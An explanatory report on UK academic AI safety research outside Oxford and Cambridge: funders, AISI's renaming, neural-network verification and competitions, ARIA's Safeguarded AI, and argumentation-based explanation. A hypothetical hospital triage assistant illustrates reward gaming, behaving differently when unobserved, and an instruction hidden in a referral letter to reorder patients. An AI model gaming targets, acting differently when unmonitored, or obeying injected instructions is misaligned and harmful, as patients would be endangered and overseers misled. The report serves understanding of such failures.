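# AI safety research at UK universities beyond Oxford and Cambridge

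## The universities, the funders and the meanings of AI safety

AI safety is research meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals that their makers did not intend. The best-known groups in the United Kingdom are at Oxford and Cambridge, but academics elsewhere have worked on parts of the subject for years, often under other names. Computer scientists at Imperial College London prove properties of neural networks. University College London (UCL) has groups on debate between AI systems and on open-ended learning, and the University of Edinburgh has engineers who study reliable language models and a centre for AI ethics. York specialises in safety engineering, and King's College London in war and nuclear strategy. Southampton has coordinated national consortia on trustworthy and responsible AI, with many other universities as partners, and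 Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer.

AI research at other UK universities overlaps with work at Oxford and Cambridge. In June 2026 the UK government announced two laboratories that involve both groups, in *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. David Barber of UCL leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. Jakob Foerster of Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with UCL and Imperial.

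### Who pays

A British university usually pays its professors' salaries, but the researchers and doctoral students who work with them depend on temporary grants. These grants usually come from research councils. An academic writes a proposal, other academics review it, and the council typically pays 80% of the full economic cost, which includes salaries, equipment and a share of the university's buildings and administration. The university pays the rest. Companies cannot apply alone. In its 2026 call for bids, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, EPSRC barred anyone based solely in industry and any consortium without a degree-awarding member. Much of the money is spent on people. BOLD plans to begin with 12 fellows and 18 PhD students, according to the University of Oxford.

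The seven research councils belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body that also includes Research England and the business funder Innovate UK. The two councils that matter most for AI safety are EPSRC, which covers engineering and the physical sciences, and AHRC, which covers the arts and humanities. UKRI promises in its strategic framework for AI to direct over £1.6 billion to the AI sector.

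The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research with a high chance of failure. It is an independent public body sponsored by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and it gives programme directors the money and freedom to design a programme, choose the teams and stop projects that do not work. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), its chief executive said it had so far committed over £500 million to programmes that support more than 200 teams, including university laboratories. Programmes can change direction suddenly, and teams have to adapt. Nora Ammann directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to provide mathematical guarantees for what AI produces. In her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she explains that ARIA moved £18 million from training models to tools for proof because AI had advanced faster than the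 original plan assumed.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests advanced AI models, some of them before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers, and briefs ministers on the risks. It also funds outside academics, including through its Challenge Fund. According to its *Grants* page, a member of AISI staff works with each shortlisted applicant to the fund on the full proposal, and AISI then pays monthly in arrears against reports on agreed milestones.

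Philanthropic and company money often comes as a named chair, a studentship or a gift to a centre. Shannon Vallor, who directs the Centre for Technomoral Futures at Edinburgh, holds a chair named after the investment firm Baillie Gifford. Some researchers hold joint posts, splitting their week between a university and another employer, usually a company laboratory or a government institute. The university keeps somebody it could not otherwise afford, and the researcher gets access to models and computing that few universities own. These posts raise concerns about independence, because a researcher whose second employer sells the system under study has a reason to be lenient.

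These funding routes differ in who picks the research question. An academic with a council grant often picks it alone, though councils set themes too. AISI and ARIA start from their own questions and look for people to answer them, so how each defines "safety" matters to university groups.

### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) linked the name to AI risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would deal with elsewhere, along with AI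 assurance.

People disagreed about how much had changed. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, claimed that it had focused on security from the start. The trade publication eWeek, in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, called the new remit a significant departure from the 2023 one, which had included social harms. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, saw a turn towards defence and pointed to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. In autumn 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the UK institute's interim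 director, which fits AI Now's reading (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*).

But the institute did not drop the older worry about systems that escape human control. Kyle himself ended his letter on the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves". In November 2026, under new directors, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It called this judgement highly uncertain, in the passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee and that The Straits Times quoted in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. So the new name narrowed the remit on the social side and hardly at all on the technical one. A group that studies bias in medical software would now do better to apply to UKRI. (ARIA, for its part, was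 still writing "UK AI Safety Institute" in its annual report of July 2026.)

### One hospital assistant, eight questions

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads the nurses' notes and the vital signs of everyone waiting in the emergency department, and ranks the patients by urgency. The AI Security Institute lists healthcare among the sectors where failures or misuse of AI could cause wide disruption. UK researchers would ask at least eight different questions about this assistant, and they would not accept one another's answers.

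Verification researchers want a proof that the system meets a stated property for every input in a given range. A natural property is that patients never move down the list by getting sicker. If *s(x)* is the urgency score of a patient with vital signs *x*, this means that *s(x′)* ≥ *s(x)* for all *x* and *x′* in the range where *x′* is at least as abnormal as *x* on every sign. Such a proof is feasible for a small network that takes six numbers. But a language model takes free text, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "a note that describes a sicker patient". One workaround is to leave the model unproved and add a short conventional program that reorders its list so that no patient with an oxygen saturation under 90% waits behind someone with no danger signs. Engineers can prove that the program always does this, whatever the model outputs.

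For systems too complex to prove directly, Ammann hopes to use certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies that the property holds. She also points out that as proof scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In the hospital example, the proof doesn't show that 90% is the right number or that the sensor was properly on the patient's finger.

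Reliability concerns how often the system performs correctly in the conditions it will actually meet, and whether it flags the cases where it is likely to be wrong. It is easy to confuse with proof because both concern getting the ranking right. To measure reliability, researchers would run the assistant on past admissions, compare its rankings with those of senior doctors, reword the notes, and count the dangerous errors. If they found none in 3,000 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 3,000, by a standard rule of thumb (at 95% confidence). In a department that sees 300 people a day, that is about two patients a week. This upper limit holds only if next winter's patients resemble the sample.

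Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a failure of alignment can look much like unreliability. An unreliable assistant misranks patients because it cannot identify the urgent ones, whereas a misaligned assistant can identify them but ranks by something else. For example, if developers trained it on the approval of managers who wanted fewer patients to wait beyond four hours, it might learn to move up whoever was closest to the limit. A more capable model would not fix this, and an accuracy test could miss it, since on a quiet day ranking by urgency and ranking by closeness to the limit give mostly the same order. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into two parts: preventing systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. A good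 answer to the first would be a restriction that holds even after testers have trained the assistant to get round it. For the second, researchers would need grounds to believe that the assistant behaves the same way when nobody is checking, which are much harder to obtain.

National security research on AI shares a funder and some vocabulary with alignment research, but the threats it studies usually start with a person. If a hospital uses AI to order its waiting list, for example, an outsider might hide an instruction in a referral letter that moves one patient to the top or scrambles the whole list. A hostile state might do the same to forty hospitals in one night if all forty had bought the same model. Researchers assess these risks by recording what skilled testers managed to do in attacks, how long it took them and how far the damage spread. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to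 draw a line in the sand* (2026), promised a bill that would toughen cyber security rules for essential services, including health, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. At universities, this category also includes research on how armed forces and nuclear states use AI.

A nurse might ask why Mrs Khan is above Mr Reid. Explainability means giving people reasons for a system's output that they can understand. A language model will nearly always give a reason when asked, but the difficulty is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. If the assistant cites Mrs Khan's chest pain, researchers can delete the chest pain from her notes and run the ranking again. If she stays at the top, and falls only when they delete the line about her arrival by ambulance, the explanation was plausible but looks unfaithful. Researchers in this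 tradition want explanations that pass such tests and that a tired nurse can use to disagree with the list. EPSRC funds this research through UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a £12 million call for speculative research solely on explainable AI.

Assurance means building justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its usual product is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting. People confuse assurance with explanation because both involve reasons, but in assurance they are reasons for a decision about the whole system, such as whether this hospital should switch it on. The argument depends heavily on the setting. It may hold for the day shift, when a senior nurse reads every ranking, and fail at four in the morning, when one nurse covers two rooms and follows the list,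 even though the software's error rate is the same. A safety case can draw on the proof about the reordering program, the measured error rate and the deletion tests, but somebody still has to argue that together they are enough.

Then a patient who was fourth on the list dies in the waiting room, and the family wants to know who is responsible. This is a question for responsible AI, the research and practice concerned with who is accountable for AI systems and how those systems should serve the people they affect. A sound safety case does not settle it, because accepting a risk on behalf of a hospital is different from being accountable to a family. The nurse followed the list, the hospital bought the system, one company adapted the model and another trained it. A satisfactory answer would assign duties so that each party had the knowledge and power to do what people now blame it for not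 doing. Law, moral argument and patients' own views count as evidence here, while a benchmark score counts for very little. Another possible outcome is a decision not to build or use the system. The University of Edinburgh (2025) emphasises this, describing its researchers and students as asking whether they should do something as well as whether they can.

Open-endedness fits least comfortably among the eight. An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. The second condition rules out randomness such as static on a screen, which is always new but teaches nobody anything. Open-endedness is hardly a standard of safety, since people can want more of it for purely scientific reasons. In *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, Ntumba lists the new laboratory's benefits as robotics, engineering, healthcare and scientific discovery.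 The safety question arises once the assistant is no longer a fixed product. It might devise its own questions for patients, find a few that predict collapse, and build on those to devise more. An error rate or a safety case from March would then describe a system that was no longer in use by June. Researchers would have to let the discoveries continue while ensuring that clinicians could still follow and veto them. A convincing answer would include a record of inventions that the staff had understood before anyone relied on them.

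Funders do not agree on how these questions fit together. UKRI groups assurance, safety, explainability and bias mitigation as one kind of technical research, while the government kept bias and assurance out of AISI. Ammann built her programme on proof, but she also wants social scientists to work out whose preferences a specification should reflect, and what would let a regulator accept a safety case that rests on a vendor's proof. The hospital example gives some support both to treating these questions as branches of one field and to treating them as separate fields that share the word "safety". Whoever writes the safety case needs answers to nearly all the other questions, but the verification researcher can finish a proof without studying ethics, and that proof would not answer the family's question. A common funder is weak evidence that these groups belong to one field. Stronger evidence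 would be that they use one another's results or that people move between them.

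## Mathematical verification of neural networks at Imperial

A trained neural network is a long formula. It multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats this over several layers. The developers know every weight, so in principle anyone can prove statements about the formula, just as one can prove that *x*² is never negative. A verification problem consists of the network, a set of permitted inputs, and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of those inputs. Much of the research concerns one condition, local robustness. Take an image *x₀* that the network correctly labels as *c*, and write *f_j(x)* for the score that the network gives to label *j*. The network is locally robust at *x₀*, with tolerance *ε*, if

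*f_c(x)* > *f_j(x)* for every other label *j*, and for every image *x* in which no value differs from *x₀* by more than *ε*.

Testing cannot establish this. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can stay the same or change by one step up or down, there are 3^3072 possible images, or about 10^1465. A billion tests would cover a negligible share of them. Testers do better by following the network's gradient towards inputs that it gets wrong, but a failed search does not prove that there are none. A verifier analyses the whole set at once and returns a proof, a counterexample (a specific input that breaks the condition), or no answer.

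Alessio Lomuscio leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL), the group at Imperial College London that works on mathematical proofs about neural networks. Its two verifiers are VENUS and VeriNet. Panagiotis Kouvaros, Elena Botoeva and Lomuscio developed VENUS with funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency, according to the website of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. Patrick Henriksen and Lomuscio developed VeriNet. VENUS had an early application in aviation. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021) ran it on two neural-network systems built by Boeing to find the conditions under which the systems operate safely and to produce counterexamples where they do not.

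### From ReLU units to linear constraints

Many networks use the nonlinear function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit is therefore linear on either side of zero. If *z* is positive for every permitted input, the unit is always active and a verifier can replace it with *z*, and if *z* is always negative, the verifier can replace it with 0. The difficulty comes from undecided units, whose input ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*.

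SAIL's *Software* page describes VENUS as a verifier that uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an undecided unit with output *y*, one adds a variable *d* that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

*y* ≥ 0,  *y* ≥ *z*,  *y* ≤ *u·d*,  *y* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *d*).

The constraints force *y* = *z* when *d* = 1 and *y* = 0 when *d* = 0. The verifier writes these constraints for the whole network, adds the negation of the condition being checked, and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy them all. If there are none, the condition holds for every permitted input.

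Solvers are fast when all variables can take fractional values but can be very slow when some must be whole numbers, so verifiers often relax the problem by letting *d* be any number between 0 and 1. The upper limit on *y* then becomes a straight line, *y* ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). Researchers call this the triangle relaxation because, on a graph, the line and the two lower limits enclose a triangle that contains the true function.

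A network with two units shows the difference. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and the task is to prove that *y* stays below 1.5.

- Interval arithmetic keeps only the smallest and largest value of each unit. Each unit can reach 1, so it bounds *y* by 2, and the proof fails.
- The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. When one adds the two, *x* cancels and *y* ≤ 1. The proof succeeds.
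- Splitting on the sign of *x* gives *y* = *x* when *x* ≥ 0 and *y* = −*x* when *x* ≤ 0. Either way *y* ≤ 1, and the proof succeeds again.

Interval arithmetic fails because it bounds each unit separately, although both depend on the same *x* and cannot peak together. VeriNet avoids this with symbolic interval propagation, which carries the bounds through the layers as expressions in the inputs, so that terms can cancel as they did here. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same comparison and adds that symbolic bounds can still be much too loose when the input range is wide.

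Relaxation can also give a bound that is too loose, as it does for *w* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x*) over the same range. The true maximum of *w* is 0, since *w* is 0 for negative *x* and −*x* for positive *x*. But at *x* = 0 the triangle allows the first unit to be as high as 1/2 while the second is 0, so the relaxation can only show that *w* ≤ 1/2. Proving that *w* stays below 0.25 therefore requires splitting.

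Each undecided unit can be active or inactive, so *k* of them give up to 2^*k* cases. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 units, the size of a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions, could give about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers rarely check them all. They use branch and bound, which splits one unit or one input range, computes bounds for each half, drops any half where the bounds already prove the condition, and splits the rest again. VENUS also looks for dependencies between units. In the first example, two cases are enough for the two undecided units, because ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) can never both be positive, and both are zero only at *x* = 0.

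### Why no method is always fast

Researchers have good reason to think that even better verifiers will take exponential time in the worst case. The argument uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "*a* or not-*b* or *c*". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check and that every other problem with quickly checkable answers can be translated into it. No known method solves all cases of 3-SAT quickly.

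One can turn any 3-SAT problem into a ReLU network whose inputs represent true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause above, ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Inputs could also be fractions, which are neither true nor false, so a second output adds up ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1) over all the variables, which is zero when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Deciding whether some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. A claimed counterexample is also easy to check by running the network on it, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

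Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used this correspondence to test verifiers, which can have bugs like any other software. Nobody knows the right answer to most verification problems in advance, so Manino built 100 networks from 3-SAT problems whose answers he did know, drawing on a construction that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools solved all 100 correctly, while another received 14 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

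Because worst cases are so slow, verifiers come in two kinds. Complete methods, such as VENUS and VeriNet, settle every question given enough time. Incomplete methods compute bounds once, without splitting, and answer "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. Both kinds should be sound, meaning that they never claim to have proved something false. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately simple incomplete tool in the 2026 competition to see how well it would do. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for the best complete tool. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that the winner proved on a set of malware classifiers, but none of 127 on a set of image networks. The image result understates the tool's ability, because the set's creators had removed the images that basic bound propagation could already settle.

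### What the competition shows

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The first edition had no ranking, but VENUS and VeriNet were among the top performers on several benchmarks, according to SAIL (2020). In 2021 VeriNet came second, and first among tools that did not use graphics processors. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists VeriNet as a participant on every benchmark, in a version that Imperial had not made public. Neither tool competed in 2026. Botoeva, who helped to create VENUS, is now at the University of Kent, and Bright, the new verifier she created with Max Peeperkorn, came seventh of 13 tools that year. The number of entrants has grown quickly from the eight teams recorded for 2025 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and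 colleagues, 2025).

The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. They then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so the highest possible total was 2,400. α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois, won with 2,344.0. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, scored 2,278.6, PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, 1,813.6, and Bright 1,000.5. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, about 94%. Its results on six of the benchmarks help explain that figure.

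| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
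| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, partly because some of them let only a single pixel vary. The winner failed on more than a third of the problems for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The transformers belong to the same family of architectures as today's language models, and the proposers had already cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The VGG-16 result therefore does not show that verifiers are close to handling language models.

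A "proved" result is also weaker evidence than a counterexample, because the organisers check counterexamples by running the network but accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT's claims may well be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had filtered out most images for which counterexamples exist, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere. Many proofs also assume exact real numbers, while computers round them, so a proof and the running network can disagree near a boundary.

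Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it came second without a penalty. Readers now have to trust a verifier whose code an AI system largely wrote, which is another reason to want its results checked. The organisers' long-term answer is to require tools to output each proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check.

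Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Lomuscio co-wrote the 2024 paper that presented one such method, and Kaulen used the method to make six image classifiers for the 2026 competition. One classifier labels 83.5% of its 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could also prove robustness for 66.0% of the 10,000 at a tolerance of 2/255. At 8/255, the figures for the same design drop to 57.2% and 35.5%, so provable robustness reduces accuracy considerably. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts across the six networks exceeded the 1,000-second limit.

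Researchers are still working on verifying larger models. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses memory limits by spreading the bound calculations for one network over several graphics processors. At Imperial, Benedikt Brückner and Lomuscio have extended verification beyond independent changes to each pixel. Their 2025 paper, listed by the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, covers convolutional perturbations, which include blurring. Lomuscio also founded Safe Intelligence, which raised £4.15 million for software based on Imperial's techniques, according to Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*. The company claims to have validated image models with up to 300 million parameters against rotation, scaling and translation, according to the profile accompanying Cichra's talk *BDD, ADR, PRD,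 WTF*. Those changes involve only a few numbers, however large the image, and the method is sound only under specified conditions.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme extends verification from a network to its surroundings, because a proof about a power grid controller is of little use if it leaves out how the grid responds. The programme requires three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the surroundings behave and how uncertain that description is; a specification, which states what must or must not happen; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the controller, acting in the world model, meets the specification. For the grid, the specification might be that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz for a day with a probability of at least 99.9%.

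Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham concerns supermartingales, a kind of proof certificate. In its simplest form, a supermartingale is a function *V* that assigns every state of the system a number of at least 0, and every unsafe state at least 1. If the expected value of *V* never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of *V*. With a starting value of 0.001, the risk is at most 0.1%. The guarantee covers only the world model, so it no longer holds if the real grid behaves in a way that the model excludes.

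In its first call for proposals, what is now Ammann's programme aimed at a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA divided the work into mathematical scaffolding, machine learning and real-world applications. The theory grants went to small teams that were to define the languages for models, specifications and certificates. The grants list of Ammann's programme includes these:

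- Ohad Kammar at Edinburgh, for the core representation underlying the programme (closed).
- Fabio Zanasi at UCL, for axioms about string diagrams, which picture probabilistic processes as boxes joined by wires (closed).
- Alexandra Silva at UCL and Cornell, for automated reasoning about randomised distributed systems (closed).
- Ekaterina Komendantskaya at Southampton and Heriot-Watt, with Robert Atkey at Strathclyde, for a quantitative logic as a foundation for verified machine learning (active).

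ARIA's list also includes theory projects at York, Bristol, Sussex, Manchester and Kent, but none at Imperial. The list doesn't give funding amounts. The University of Oxford published the amounts for its own projects, which ranged from £85,000 to £682,000. Nine more teams began work on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

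ARIA has since dropped its original plan for the programme's machine-learning strand, cancelled the second round of funding for applications in physical systems, and let the existing application projects finish. Ammann took over as director from David Dalrymple, who became technical adviser. By November 2026 the programme had two strands: an open-source toolkit with which AI agents can produce formally verified work, and applications in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity strand provides £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. ARIA says that the rapid progress of AI refuted its assumption that high-risk systems might not become openly available. That assumption mattered because a gatekeeper protects people only if dangerous systems have to pass through it.

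### The missing specification

Every proof in this section starts from a property that someone has written down. The main objection to verification as a route to safe AI is that nobody can write down the properties a general-purpose model should have. Imperial College London's *Neural network verification in search of the missing spec* explains why this is difficult even for ordinary networks. Developers use machine learning when they cannot state the rule they want, and train on examples instead. Without a rule, it is unclear what would count as a bug. The problem is far worse for an assistant that answers any question in any language, since no formula separates good medical advice from bad.

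That project responded by formalising more kinds of property. Engineers at Collins Aerospace did this for a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. They specified that more wear should not lengthen the prediction and that certain readings should keep it within a stated range. A new version of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, can also compare two runs of the same network. The hospital property from the previous section, that patients never move down the list by getting sicker, requires such a comparison. These partial specifications are useful and suit systems with a narrow job, but the list of properties for a chatbot would never be complete.

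Komendantskaya and her colleagues worked on a narrower language problem, a small classifier that screens questions before a larger model answers them. One of their two datasets covers medical queries, and the other covers users asking whether they are talking to a machine. They generated misspellings and paraphrases of a sentence, converted each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the same, correct answer everywhere in the box. In 2026 the best tools settled all 1,080 cases and found the property false in 662 of them. A proof may not cover a paraphrase that nobody generated, since it may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

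Ammann's current programme instead verifies what a general-purpose model produces and leaves the model itself unproved. If an AI agent writes a program and a proof that the program never reads memory it should not, a checker can accept or reject the proof without any information about the agent. This largely meets the objection for software, where programmers have long written precise requirements, but it does not help with a diagnosis or advice. The objection therefore holds against any claim to prove a general-purpose model safe as a whole, but not against proofs about narrow networks or about the parts of a model's output that have a checkable standard. ARIA did not cite missing specifications as a reason for its change of course, but it now hopes to demonstrate its tools in fields such as secure hardware, energy grids and supply chains, where engineers already put many of their requirements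 into numbers.

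## Explanation, argument and debate at Imperial and UCL

Much of the research on AI explanation at Imperial and UCL depends on the idea that people can often judge an answer by asking for the reasons behind it, even when nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A doctor, for example, can often tell good medical advice from bad this way. The research involves four notions that people tend to confuse: explainability, interpretability, faithfulness and contestability.

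A system can be explainable without its explanations being faithful, as when the hospital assistant cited Mrs Khan's chest pain but ranked her by her arrival in an ambulance. Interpretability concerns the model's internals. A specialist might trace the ranking to units in the network that respond to the word "ambulance", though perhaps in terms that no nurse could use. Even a faithful explanation may leave the nurse unable to correct the ranking. Contestability is whether a person can challenge a decision and change it. A chat window offers only a weak form of it, because the nurse can type that the heart trace belongs to another patient, but nothing guarantees that the ranking will then change in the right direction.

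### Computational argumentation

Francesca Toni's group at Imperial tries to achieve both faithfulness and contestability through computational argumentation, which represents a dispute as a graph. The nodes are arguments, and the arrows show which arguments attack or support others. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments are considered. A fixed rule then calculates its final strength from the base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

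For language models the group has mostly used a rule called DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It combines the attackers, with strengths *a₁* to *aₙ*, into one number,

*A* = 1 − (1 − *a₁*)(1 − *a₂*)…(1 − *aₙ*),

and combines the supporters into a number *S* in the same way. Either number is 0 if there are no such arguments. A claim with base score *b* then has the final strength

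*b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if *S* ≥ *A*, and *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if *A* > *S*.

If support exceeds attack by 0.2, the claim's score therefore moves a fifth of the way from its base score to 1, and if attack exceeds support by the same amount, it moves a fifth of the way to 0.

Suppose the claim that Mrs Khan should go before Mr Reid has a neutral base score of 0.5. Her chest pain supports it at 0.8 and her normal heart trace attacks it at 0.6, so the claim scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If a second attacking argument, that she has had the same pain for years, is added at 0.5, the combined attack becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This equals the support, so the claim returns to 0.5. If the nurse then finds that the heart trace belongs to someone else and sets that argument to 0, the attack falls to 0.5 and the claim rises to 0.65.

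The DF in DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free" and refers to a fault in an older rule, QuAD, which *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) sets out in full. QuAD calculates one score from the attackers alone and another from the supporters alone, then averages them, but it skips the averaging if a claim has only supporters. A claim with a base score of 0.5 and one supporter with a strength of 0.8 therefore scores 0.9. Adding an attacker with a strength of only 0.001 lowers that score by about 0.2, to 0.7, whereas under DF-QuAD it lowers the score by less than 0.001. This matters especially for language models, because they can always produce another weak objection.

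Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) used the rule with language models in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. Their system prompts a model for one argument for a claim and one against, has it rate how convincing each argument is, and then applies DF-QuAD. It counts the claim as true if the final score is above 0.5. Because the verdict is calculated from the graph, the graph faithfully explains how the system got from the arguments to the verdict.

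They tested seven models on 500 claims from each of three sources: common misconceptions, questions that call for strategic reasoning, and medical examinations. Accuracy was about the same as with chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-4o mini judged 81% of the claims about misconceptions correctly, compared with 79% using chain of thought. The larger GPT-4o, which they ran only on the medical claims, scored 83%, compared with 85% using chain of thought.

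Those figures overstate how much the arguments contribute, because they come from a version in which the model also gives the claim itself a base score that no argument supports. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly how confident it was in each medical claim, the answer was right 82% of the time, so the arguments added one point. When they fixed the claim's base score at 0.5, so that only the arguments determined the result, accuracy fell to 74%. The faithfulness guarantee covers only the arithmetic, not why the model scored one argument at 0.8 or whether that argument is true or hallucinated.

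Users can contest the system's verdicts, but only to a limited extent. In one example, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who spotted the fallacy in that argument could change the verdict to true by lowering the score to 0.5. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding or strengthening an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength. It may not raise it either, because DF-QuAD satisfies monotonicity but not strict monotonicity, as *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 regardless of the other attackers' strengths, so refuting one of the others does not change the result. The quadratic energy model, a rival rule, satisfies strict monotonicity.

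The group's newer system gives every claim a base score of 0.5, which removes the unexplained opinion. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train one model to produce arguments and another to score them, and add a third verdict, "uncertain", for claims whose final score is near the middle. On two datasets, the system did better than earlier argumentative systems and was competitive with models that answer directly. But the reward for producing arguments depends on whether the final verdict is right, so a false argument that pushes the score in the right direction can earn the full reward unless the scoring model gives it a low score.

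### Measuring faithfulness

An ordinary language model has no such graph. Its explanation is more text from the same network. Researchers usually don't know the process that led to the answer, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out, so they can't compare the explanation with it and rely on tests like deleting Mrs Khan's chest pain from her notes.

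Pepa Atanasova, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues published two tests of this kind in 2023. In the counterfactual test, they insert a word into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention the word, the explanation fails, because it left out something that affected the answer. In the other test, they build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Building these inputs takes hand-written rules, and the rules they wrote for two datasets do not work on a third.

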